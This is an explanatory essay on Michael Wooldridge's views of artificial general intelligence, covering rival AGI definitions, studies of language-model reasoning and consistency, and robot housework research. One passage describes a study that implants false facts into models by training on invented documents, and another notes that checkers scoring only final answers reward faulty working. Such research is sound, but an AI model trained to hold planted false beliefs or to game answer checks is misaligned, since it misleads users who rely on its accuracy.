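# Michael Wooldridge on artificial general intelligence: definitions, missing abilities and forecasts

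## What Wooldridge means by general intelligence

Michael Wooldridge (born 1966) is a British computer scientist and the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Oxford. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng*, he is one of the founders of research on multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how AI systems interact. The public knows him better for his popular books and lectures. His books for general readers include a Ladybird Expert guide to AI (2018), *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) and *Life Lessons from Game Theory* (2026). In 2023 he gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a regular event on British television. He won the Michael Faraday Prize for 2025, which is given to scientists for explaining their subject to lay audiences, and gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*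 (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised".

Wooldridge thinks that current AI systems are remarkable, but that machines able to do whatever a person can do are still far off. The strength of the second claim depends on what "whatever a person can do" includes, and he has given several answers over the years.

For most of its history, AI produced only narrow AI, which means systems for one kind of task, such as playing chess or finding abnormalities on X-rays. A narrow system may beat every human at its task yet be useless for anything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Wooldridge usually calls "general AI", would be a single system able to do a very wide range of tasks, as a person can. The field has no agreed definition of AGI. Wooldridge did not take the idea very seriously until June 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3.

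GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is made up of simple connected units, and its parameters are the numbers that determine how those units respond to one another. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. During training, it predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next word. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 500 billion words, many of them from the web. Companies usually add a further round of training to make the model useful to talk to. Wooldridge compares GPT-3 to the autocomplete on his phone, which has learned from his messages to his wife that "I'm going to be" is often followed by "late" or "in the pub".

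Researchers were startled by emergent capabilities, which are abilities that a model shows although its makers did not design or train it for them. Given that Tom is taller than Dick by three inches, and Dick taller than Harry by two, GPT-3 could work out the difference in height between Tom and Harry, although nobody had trained it on the meaning of "taller than". It then gave the wrong answer when asked whether two siblings can each be taller than the other. Still, this one program could do many different things, and people began to ask whether it was the missing ingredient for general AI.

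### Four versions of general AI

Wooldridge addressed that question in a public lecture in December 2023 for the Alan Turing Institute (2023), Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He described four versions of general AI, starting with the most demanding.

The first is a machine that can do everything a human being can. It could tell a joke, write a sonnet, read a book and answer questions about it, cook an omelette, tidy the house, ride a bicycle and load the dishwasher. We can call this *full general AI*, though the label is not Wooldridge's. He did not think it was imminent, because machines that handle objects in the real world were far less advanced than ChatGPT. He repeated a colleague's prediction that the first company to build a machine that loads a dishwasher reliably and safely will be worth a trillion dollars, and that this will not happen any time soon.

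The second version, which we can call *cognitive general AI*, leaves out the physical world but includes everything that requires mental ability, such as reasoning, answering questions about a picture and interpreting a sound. Wooldridge said of this version, "I think we are much closer", but added that the field was not there yet.

The third version is narrower still and covers any task that a person can do in ordinary written language. A system that drafted flawless contracts but could not interpret a photograph would satisfy this version but fail the second. Wooldridge said that ChatGPT and its rivals did not qualify in 2023 because they got things wrong all the time, but that intuitively the goal did not look far off.

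The last and least ambitious is what he called an augmented large language model, an LLM with specialist programs attached. When given a specialised task, the model calls the right program instead of attempting the task itself. Wooldridge found this inelegant as science but very useful, and expected it within a couple of years. This prediction, at least, was right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which analyses 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, describes the later ones as outsourcing "reasoning" to tools.

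The augmented model doesn't quite fit the list. Versions one to three describe what a machine can do, but this one describes how it is built, and its abilities will depend on what its builders attach. Wooldridge partly addresses this by adding that such a system should make far fewer mistakes than the models of 2023.

He also complained that people first used general AI to mean the first version, but by 2023 seemed to mean the fourth. The term's history only partly supports this. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. That is at least close to full general AI. But Shane Legg, who also co-wrote the paper, and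 Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, and they meant a machine that can do the *cognitive* tasks people typically do. The mental-only reading is therefore more than twenty years old and was not invented to make chatbots look more capable. Wooldridge may, however, have been thinking of the field's older ambitions rather than the term.

The four versions rest on a picture of human general intelligence that Wooldridge put on a slide in the lecture. He marked mental abilities in blue, including logical reasoning, planning and the use of natural language. He marked physical abilities in red. These were moving around, finding one's way, hand-eye coordination and fiddly manual work, where he said robots' hands are nowhere near as good as a carpenter's or a plumber's. He also listed understanding what one sees and hears, where he acknowledged some progress. He then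 graded the LLMs of the day. Only natural language got an unqualified pass, and much of the rest got a question mark or a cross. He said the list was far from complete and had taken him half an hour. The grades are three years old, and the one for mathematical reasoning is clearly out of date.

Wooldridge treats intelligence as a set of separate abilities, and "general" means having the whole set, so excelling at one ability does not make up for lacking another. This is why he is no longer much interested in the Turing test as a target. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, which he thinks examines only a small part of intelligence. When an audience member asked whether people might simply be very large language models with very large movement models attached, he answered that humans are great apes that evolved to understand the Earth at ground level and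 other great apes.

Two years later he offered a simpler marker. Bonnet (2025), in *The real story of AI's rise from winters to workplaces*, quotes him as saying that AGI would be a system that "could do anything that a minimum wage human worker could do". He again gave a domestic example, saying that people can ask an AI about quantum mechanics, but no AI can come into their home, find the kitchen, tidy it and load the dishwasher.

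The marker requires less than full general AI, because minimum-wage jobs don't involve writing sonnets or proving theorems. It still includes the physical abilities on the slide, because much low-paid work is cleaning, carrying, cooking and caring. It is also easier to apply. "Anything a human being can do" does not specify which human being, and no single person can do everything that people can do, but most people have a fair idea of what an employer may expect of someone on the minimum wage.

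### Three rival definitions

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Wooldridge's definition in requiring systems to outperform humans, but looser in requiring this only for "most" work. The charter does not specify whether "most" is measured by tasks, hours or wages, or whether the work of cleaners and builders counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence for the meaning of a text from 2018. The company has not clarified the matter since. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

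In the DeepMind paper, Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Exceptional" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general, and a general system must manage a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They write that physical ability makes a system more general, but they explicitly do not require it. They classed ChatGPT in 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They place what most people mean by AGI at "Competent", which requires a system to reach the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

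*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI as the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. These include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing, but deliberately exclude motor skill and touch. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

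### A mathematician that cannot clean

A fairly good description of the best models of 2026 is a system that can prove new theorems and write good software but cannot clean a kitchen. This description leaves out how the system performs on other tasks, so the table covers two cases. In the first, the system can only prove theorems and write software. In the second, it also works unattended and outperforms most skilled adults at every other mental task.

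| Definition | Theorems and software only | Every other mental task as well |
|---|---|---|
| Full general AI | Not general | Not general |
| Cognitive general AI | Not general | General |
| Any task in written language | Not general | General |
| Augmented language model | Depends on how its makers built it | Depends on how its makers built it |
| Minimum-wage worker | Not general | Not general |
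| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | AGI, unless manual jobs count towards "most" work |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow AI of a high grade | AGI, "Competent" or better |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Far below 100% | 100%, so AGI |

The mathematics section of the Hendrycks scale stops at the calculus an educated adult might know, and GPT-5 already had its full ten points. A system that went on to solve problems no living mathematician had solved would gain nothing there. Software earns no points as such, because the scale leaves out specialised know-how of economic value. An OpenAI-style definition would weigh mathematics and software by the paid work they cover, which for software is a great deal.

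The DeepMind paper classifies systems as either *narrow* or *general*, but real systems fall between the two. A program with two hundred skills is hardly narrow, yet calling it general may overstate its breadth. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports.

### Whether physical work belongs in the definition

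Nearly all the disagreement in the second column of the table is about whether general intelligence should include physical tasks in a kitchen. One argument for leaving them out is that a mathematician paralysed in an accident can no longer wash a plate, yet nobody concludes that she has lost her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill for much the same reason, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", that is, its motors and cameras. Another argument is practical. Morris and colleagues expect that "Competent AGI", which needs no hands, may bring rapid social change. Anyone who reserved the term "AGI" for machines that can also load a dishwasher would have no name for that event while it was happening.

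Krakauer adds an argument from psychology, where "general intelligence" has had a technical meaning since 1904. It refers to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on the others. This is a correlation between abilities and does not depend on how many abilities there are. He looked for the same pattern in 19 language models across five benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with 40 to 60% in humans. In that strict sense the models already have general intelligence, whether or not they can work in a kitchen. Krakauer acknowledges that the figure is somewhat inflated, because newer models are better than older ones at everything, which raises the correlations. All five benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or programming, so the results cannot show whether physical skill would follow the same pattern.

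The same mathematician also gives a reason to include cleaning a kitchen in the definition of general intelligence. She still knows how to do it. She could talk a helper through the job, and she would notice a glass too near the edge. Tidying an unfamiliar room takes perception, planning, memory and frequent adjustment to small surprises, which are all mental abilities. Having a person operate a robot by remote control can show whether the robot lacks these abilities or adequate hardware. If the person can clean the kitchen with the same arms and cameras but the robot's own software cannot, the hardware isn't the problem.

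Psychologists' own classification of abilities also includes physical ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. The Hendrycks paper left these three out, though McGrew is an author. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is also an author, and in 2022 he had proposed working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen as one of five tests for AGI.

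Requiring physical work sets the bar where machines are weakest, and Wooldridge would probably agree, since he told his 2023 audience that the difficult problems in AI are "surprisingly mundane". A test of generality has to examine weaknesses, because even a narrow system does well when tested only on its strengths. But confusion arises when two people use the same word for different claims. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, offers a good remedy by treating generality as always relative to a stated scope and standard, never to all conceivable tasks. Once the scope is stated, the dishwasher example is a good reply to anyone who predicts full general AI within a few years, but it doesn't answer a prediction of cognitive general AI, which Wooldridge thought was much closer in 2023.

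## What he says language models lack: truth, consistency and reasoning

In his 2023 lecture for the Alan Turing Institute, Wooldridge described asking an early language model who he was. It described a BBC broadcaster and then an Australian health minister, both of whom share his name. When he specified the Michael Wooldridge at Oxford, it correctly described an AI researcher but wrongly said he had started his undergraduate degree at Cambridge. The story illustrates much of his case against trusting such systems.

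A language model is trained to continue text in the most likely way. The web holds thousands of biographies of Oxford and Cambridge professors, and many of those professors took their first degree at one of the two, so "Cambridge" is a likely continuation whether or not it is true of this professor. The resulting errors are plausible. Wooldridge said readers would have found it odd if the model had named a university in Uzbekistan, but nobody questions Cambridge. The model produces the false sentence in the same way as the true one before it, without looking the fact up in a database, and he concludes that it cannot tell them apart. He told Bonnet in 2025 that a model "has no conception of what the truth is", and he thinks the flaw is "baked into the technology".

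This explains well why the errors are so convincing. It also suggests that most errors should concern facts that few documents mention, such as where a particular professor got his first degree, because the most likely continuation is usually true on subjects that thousands of documents cover accurately.

The last step, that a model cannot tell when it is wrong, is weaker. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris", but when the model has to name an obscure professor's university, the probability may be spread over a dozen names. That spread is a rough signal of doubt, because it also grows when there are many ways to word the same fact. The training goal doesn't prevent a model from using such a signal to decline a question, but finding out whether models do so requires measurement.

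### The charges of the Faraday lecture

By February 2026 Wooldridge had a longer list of complaints. *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), a report from his Oxford college, Hertford, says he stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI and quotes him calling the new systems "quite marvellously weird". But he thinks they fail basic tests of rational intelligence. The abstract published by the Royal Society calls them "hopelessly inconsistent" and "comically suggestible", with no sense of the limits of their knowledge or abilities. In the lecture he added that they struggle to revise their beliefs coherently when new information arrives. He also complained that they are disembodied, a separate argument about the physical world.

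Wooldridge helped gather some of the evidence of inconsistency as a co-author of *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models 1,216 reasoning problems from seven data sources, each in both standard English and African American Vernacular English. A consistent reasoner who understood both dialects would do equally well on both versions. Almost all the widely used models tested were brittle on the dialect versions. Using rules to insert features of the dialect into the standard prompts also lowered performance, but by less than the versions written by people did.

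Probability theory provides a standard of coherence for judging the charge about beliefs. Suppose the odds on a claim start at 1 to 1. One piece of evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true, and a second is half as likely. A rational reasoner multiplies the odds by 4 and by ½ and ends at 2 to 1, or about 67%, whichever piece comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests models against this standard by shuffling a fixed set of evidence and comparing the probabilities a model gives after each ordering. A model whose answer depends on the order does not have coherent beliefs in this sense, even if each single update looks sensible.

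*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports an experiment closer to Wooldridge's complaint. The researchers implanted false facts in models by training them further on invented documents, then pointed out that these contradicted other known facts. The models did not give up the false facts, though they were much more likely to do so when the contrary evidence came in an authoritative form. That looks like suggestibility as much as reasoning, although implanted facts may be harder to correct than ordinary ones.

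Wooldridge contrasts this with what he calls algorithmic intelligence, in which a computer works out precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems. A sorting program, for example, follows the same steps for every list, and a programmer can prove that it will put any list in order. Language models, in his account, work mainly by matching patterns across vast amounts of data, and nobody can give a similar proof for them. Most people had expected AI to be remorselessly logical instead.

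### Can a language model follow an algorithm?

Wooldridge and his co-authors tested the contrast by asking language models to carry out the steps of an algorithm. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber et al., 2024), they showed short programs to six models and asked for the output. The models could not run the code and had to trace it themselves. Most of the tests used three runs of 30 programs each.

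GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reliable on programs of 10 to 50 lines that only added, subtracted and copied numbers, while three of the other models failed even on short ones. Programs with loops inside loops were harder. Two nested loops of *n* rounds each take about *n*² steps, and three take about *n*³. The better models' accuracy fell most steeply once the number of steps grew faster than *n*².

The most telling test used five well-known algorithms, each paired with a slight variant of the same length and difficulty. One pair was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and the less famous Padovan sequence, in which each number is the sum of those two and three places back. A machine that executed the code would handle both equally well. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on the famous versions and much worse on the variants. When given lists of 40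 numbers to sort, GPT-3.5 stopped tracing the algorithm. It recognised the code as a sorting program and wrote out a sorted list, often correctly.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the models are "not even 'Chinese rooms'", a reference to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The models fall short of the comparison because they don't follow rules as the man does.

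However, GPT-4 did better on several tasks when they told it to go through a program instruction by instruction and report the state after each round. On one task, which involved tracking goods that two traders exchanged, it matched a real code interpreter for sequences of medium length. So GPT-4 had at least part of the ability, but didn't show it with the usual prompt.

In a follow-up, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025), La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model the same kinds of problem as code and as stories. Performance on the two forms mostly rose and fell together. Their errors on the stories were often bookkeeping mistakes, such as taking goods from one trader without giving them to the other. The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not apply to the models of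 late 2026.

### From predicting text to "no reasoning"

In the 2023 lecture, Wooldridge said of language models, "There is no reasoning going on at all", and called the technology a glorified autocomplete. Yet he also showed the audience why GPT-3 had astonished him. He read out eight questions from a 1990s test of common sense, five of which GPT-3 got right. Besides the sum about Tom, Dick and Harry, it answered correctly that Tom cannot be taller than himself and that a sister can be taller than her brother. Twenty years earlier, he said, researchers would have written the rules for "taller than" into a program by hand. GPT-3's wrong answers included that north is on the left of a map and that cars came before ships.

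"Autocomplete" describes the network's training goal rather than what goes on inside it, which makes his two statements easier to reconcile. Training scores only the output, so the network can use any internal procedure that predicts well. The question about the three men's heights, for example, has about 144 billion versions if it can use a thousand first names and differences of one to twelve inches. At 24 words each, they would total about 3.4 trillion words, roughly seven times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, so GPT-3 cannot have memorised them all. A network that learns to ignore the names and add the two numbers will predict the next word better, so training will favour it.

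This doesn't prove that GPT-3 added any numbers. It may have learned a template with slots for names and numbers, plus a small table of sums, and its failure on the question about two siblings suggests that it handles "taller than" unreliably. But a template with slots is close to a rule. "Pattern matching" can mean anything from repeating a stored sentence to applying a general rule to a new case, and the strength of Wooldridge's claim depends greatly on which meaning is used.

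Memorisation is a recurring problem in such tests, because the questions may be on the web. In their 2025 paper, La Malfa and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the beginnings of items from a published test, and it completed them almost word for word, including the answers. *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Wooldridge, avoids this problem by inventing new symbols. It used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A language model represents each word or symbol as a list of numbers. The researchers gave each new symbol a random list, then adjusted only those lists during training. They trained the models on statements such as "the first is smaller than the second" and "the second is smaller than the third", and tested them on pairs that had not appeared in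 training.

They looked for the logical properties of "taller than". Nothing is taller than itself (irreflexivity). If A is taller than B, then B is not taller than A (asymmetry). If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C (transitivity).

With minimal information, the models did not learn transitivity and asymmetry as rules. Llama scored at least 97% on transitivity but 1% on asymmetry, because every training example had been true and it answered "yes" to almost everything. When the researchers added contrasting examples, average accuracy across three relations ("smaller than", "equal to" and "is a subset of") rose to 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, against a baseline of 49%. These scores are better than chance but poor for rules that a child can apply.

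Llama was right 61% of the time about symbols two places apart in the order and 90% of the time about symbols eight or nine places apart. A reasoner who worked through the chain link by link would find the distant pairs harder. People who compare two numbers also do better when the numbers are far apart. The lists that Llama learned for the new symbols formed a shape like the one it already had for the numbers 0 to 99. It seems to have placed the symbols on something like a number line and compared their positions roughly, which differs from both formal deduction and autocomplete in the ordinary sense.

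### What later training changed

The companies have since added another kind of training. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, traces the change to OpenAI's o1 of 2024. That model showed that training a model to write out long working before it answers improves its mathematics and programming. Usually, the model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct answers.

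This matters for Wooldridge's argument because it changes what the model is trained to do. He reasons that training a model to be plausible pushes it towards plausible answers. By the same reasoning, training it on checked answers pushes it towards correct ones, at least where a checker exists. He also said in 2023 that a model does not pause to think about the best answer. A model that writes pages of working, finds a mistake and starts again does something at least functionally similar. But a checker that tests only the final answer will reward faulty working that happens to produce the right one, and many questions, such as whether a eulogy is tactful, have no checker.

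Wooldridge's own recent research takes language models' abilities seriously. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, starts from the worry that people will soon be unable to set questions hard enough for the best models or to check the answers. In the study, eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 in all, and answered one another's questions. An answer counts as correct if no rival model can point to a specific error that survives scrutiny, because judging one alleged error is much easier than certifying a long proof. Models judged the alleged errors, and people made the final decision where those models disagreed.

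With a stronger model as the reference, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. When the models criticised answers, their verdicts agreed with the reference 88 to 96% of the time, even for the weak ones. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. This seems to conflict with the claim that models cannot tell what is true, since in mathematics, at least, even a model that usually gets the answer wrong can often recognise a wrong answer.

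### Hard problems and proof checkers

The problems that models can solve have also become much harder. Marro and colleagues describe how the standard tests went in about five years from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems and then to FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that can take an expert hours or days. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 31.3% on the fourth.

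These problems are well defined and have precise answers, so they fall under algorithmic intelligence. A model that solves fewer than half of them is not reliable enough to have algorithmic intelligence in Wooldridge's sense, but a proof checker can make up for some of that unreliability. For example, if the model writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, the user can discard the attempts that fail.

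Wooldridge could reply that the checker, not the model, then guarantees correctness, since the model may produce many plausible but broken proofs before one passes. This is a fair point about reliability, because one checked success doesn't show how often the model is right at the first attempt. In his scheme, a model with a proof checker attached is an augmented language model, the least ambitious of his four versions of general AI.

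But a proof checker only accepts or rejects the proofs it is given. It doesn't produce them, and blind guessing would almost never produce a long one. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and depend on referees, but nobody concludes that the referees do the reasoning. If what the model does is still called pattern matching, then pattern matching can solve some problems that take experts days, and the phrase no longer describes much of a limit.

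The reply is stronger outside mathematics. As Marro and colleagues point out, formal verification doesn't cover tasks with informal or partial specifications, and even where it applies, a person must confirm that the formal statement matches what was intended. Lean can't check a medical opinion or a biography, so the user has only the model's answer, and it matters a great deal whether the model responds "I don't know" when it should.

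### Guessing and declining

A useful test of this has to count wrong answers and refusals separately. For example, two models could each answer 600 of 1,000 factual questions correctly, but the first might get 240 wrong and decline 160, while the second gets 20 wrong and declines 380.

Both models would score 60% on an exam that counts only right answers. A user would notice a large difference, because the first model gives 840 answers, 29% of them wrong, and the second gives 620, about 3% of them wrong. Counting only wrong answers would also mislead, since a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

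Two models that learned to predict the same text could come to differ in this way, because developers also choose how to score answers in later training. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise the score but never lower it, so training will encourage it. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and "I don't know" still scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half. Training under the second rule therefore rewards a model for distinguishing questions it is likely to answer correctly from those it isn't.

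Some evidence also indicates that models can detect more errors than their first answers suggest. In the experiments in *Believe It or Not*, models that had just repeated an implanted false fact were better at spotting it when researchers asked them to criticise the answer, especially if told that another model had written it.

The flaw therefore looks more like a matter of degree than a permanent result of the training goal. Even the second model in the example sometimes guesses wrongly, and those guesses may be as plausible as the one about Cambridge. His 2023 advice to check the facts before using a model's answer for anything serious is still sensible with either model. But "no sense of their limits" would be too strong for a model that declined to answer 380 times out of 400, provided it also answered a good share of the questions it could get right.

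## Why Wooldridge gives weight to the physical world

Wooldridge had already criticized current AI as disembodied before the Faraday lecture, in a 2022 commentary, *What Is Missing from Contemporary AI? The World*. He argued that large models have no experience of the world they describe, and that systems that learn by acting in a simulation should learn in the physical world instead.

A robot can learn about the world by acting in it, but trial and error with a real machine is slow and dangerous. If learning to stack plates took a million attempts at 30 seconds each, one robot working day and night would need almost a year and would break many plates. A thousand simulated robots could make as many attempts in about eight hours without breaking any, which is why researchers use simulators. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it, so a robot trained in one that leaves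 out grease gets no practice with greasy plates.

Text is easy and safe to learn from, but it describes the world only indirectly and leaves out much of what people know. As the robotics company Physical Intelligence points out in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), nobody posts instructions on how to move your arm when you clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how but can't put it into words. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, made a similar complaint in Stanford CRFM's *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021). He called language models "castles in the air", useful but without any grounding in sensing and movement.

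Wooldridge made a concession for Gato, a system that DeepMind announced in 2022. Gato is a single network that can chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, so at least one such model was not confined to text. But most of the tasks it learned were games and other simulations, so his objection still partly applies to it.

### The debt to Rodney Brooks

The argument goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Wooldridge discusses in his history of AI. In the extract published as *Hitting the Books* (2021), Wooldridge recalls that as a student in the late 1980s he found Brooks's ideas close to heresy. Researchers then commonly tested their programs in the Blocks World, a simulated tabletop resembling a simple warehouse, where a program rearranges blocks. Brooks objected that the simulation skips everything difficult about moving real blocks, starting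 with seeing where they are, so a program that masters it would be useless in a warehouse. Wooldridge admits he has written Blocks World papers himself.

Brooks also criticised how such programs worked. They observed their surroundings, reasoned about what to do, acted and started again. If someone moved a block while the program was reasoning, it carried on as though nothing had changed. Brooks wanted behaviour tied closely to the situation, and thought that intelligence would emerge from a machine's interaction with its environment, without a central store of knowledge.

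Wooldridge follows Brooks only partly. Brooks rejected the assumption that researchers can split intelligence into components and work on each separately, whereas Wooldridge, in a 2023 slide, lists mental and physical abilities one by one and grades them. He mainly takes from Brooks a distrust of simulations and the view that perception and movement are the hard part.

### Stop signs on a truck

In his 2023 lecture for the Alan Turing Institute, Wooldridge said that if the audience took home one thing about how AI differs from human intelligence, it should be a video of a Tesla's display. The display shows what the car's software detects on the road. In the video, signs keep appearing ahead and rushing towards the car. The camera then pans up to show a truck carrying a load of them. (Wooldridge remarked that the icons looked like traffic lights and took them to be American stop signs. The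 argument works with either.)

The network had learned from many hours of street footage with labels for stop signs, trucks and pedestrians. Wooldridge said this footage had never included a truck carrying stop signs, so the network's output was a best guess. He conceded that the guess was partly right, because the objects were stop signs.

The software therefore put the signs in the wrong place. It probably treated each sign as fixed to the ground, as nearly all signs are. If the car and the truck both travel at 30 metres per second, 40 metres apart, the car would reach a sign fixed to the ground in 1.3 seconds, but a sign on the truck stays 40 metres away. The software would keep drawing a sign, moving it towards the car and then detecting a "new" one on the truck. A human driver who had never seen such a truck would not be confused, because she knows what stop signs are for.

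A similar mistake can have worse effects. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, describes a Tesla that kept stopping abruptly at one spot. Its owner eventually noticed a billboard there that showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

These are good examples of failure outside the training data, but they are weaker evidence for the commentary's thesis. The Tesla network failed even though it had learned from real streets rather than from a simulator or web pages. Text can also convey the knowledge it lacked quite well, namely that road signs don't apply while they are being transported.

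Wooldridge could reply that watching footage is not experience, because the network never acted and saw what followed. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, cite a 1963 experiment to support this distinction. Two kittens received the same visual input, but only one controlled its own movement, and only that kitten's vision developed normally. But a kitten's visual system may need something that a neural network doesn't. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Do current AI models have congenital learning disability*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues by contrast that machines should learn as much as they can by observation, because real-world trials are costly and dangerous. *A Call for Embodied AI* also recommends training in simulators, which Wooldridge distrusts.

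### The kitchen claim and Moravec's paradox

Wooldridge made the best-known version of his argument in June 2025, in *AI will book your holiday, but won't clean your kitchen… yet*. He wrote that AI could handle PhD-level mathematics, but that no robot could enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, clean it and fill the dishwasher. He called this one of the technology's "quirky paradoxes".

The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people find hard, with outlining every cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in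 the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining cats until the 2010s.

One explanation is that our ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so evolution made our brains very good at handling objects, and we don't notice how much work it involves. Physical Intelligence adds an explanation based on data. Machines can now learn many skills that nobody knows how to program, but only from examples, and the web has far more examples of written argument than of people working with their hands.

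The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that nobody has tested it, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, but nobody writes papers about it, so the comparison leaves out such cases. Narayanan also points out that if the paradox were a law, scientific research would be automated before folding clothes.

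He is right that it makes a poor forecasting rule. Erdil's own example is a task that machines eventually mastered. The explanation based on a shortage of data is more useful because it can be tested. If that shortage is the main obstacle, robots should improve a lot when someone collects more examples.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Two months before Wooldridge's article, Physical Intelligence had published a test of this kind. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers. The model was first trained on images and text from the web, and then learned to imitate recordings of robots at work. About 400 hours of these recordings showed mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. Much of the rest came from other kinds of robot. Imitation avoids the choice in Wooldridge's commentary, because the recordings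 show real objects and the model can learn from them without breaking a million plates.

Given an order such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model uses images from the robot's cameras to generate a smaller task, such as "pick up the cup". It then generates the robot's movements about a second at a time. This is the old cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, but it is fast enough for the robot to cope when people interfere with its work, which answers much of Brooks's complaint.

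The final tests took place in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes, which is slow for moving four dishes. Nobody steered the robot, and Black and colleagues wrote that it "consistently" succeeded. But they scored the share of steps completed rather than whole jobs, so a robot that picked up all four dishes and dropped two on the floor would get six points out of eight. They also excluded some runs they had cancelled because of robot failures or lack of time.

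In a separate test with single objects, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports a success rate of 83% with kinds of object that were in the training data. On a drawer task with kinds that were not, such as a funnel and safety goggles, the rate was 94%. Even 94% is low for housework, because if errors are independent and the robot never retries, it would put away twenty items without a mistake only 29% of the time.

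In the same test, success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74% without the web data, and to 31% without the recordings of stationary robots in other homes. So web data does help a robot handle unfamiliar objects, contrary to the strongest reading of Wooldridge's thesis, but physical data helps more. Earlier robot training also mattered in a later experiment on harder chores, which included washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. After training on a few hours of examples per task, the company's newer model averaged 52% success. A model with the same web knowledge but no earlier robot training completed none of the chores. Benjie Holson, who had devised the chores as a challenge, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do.

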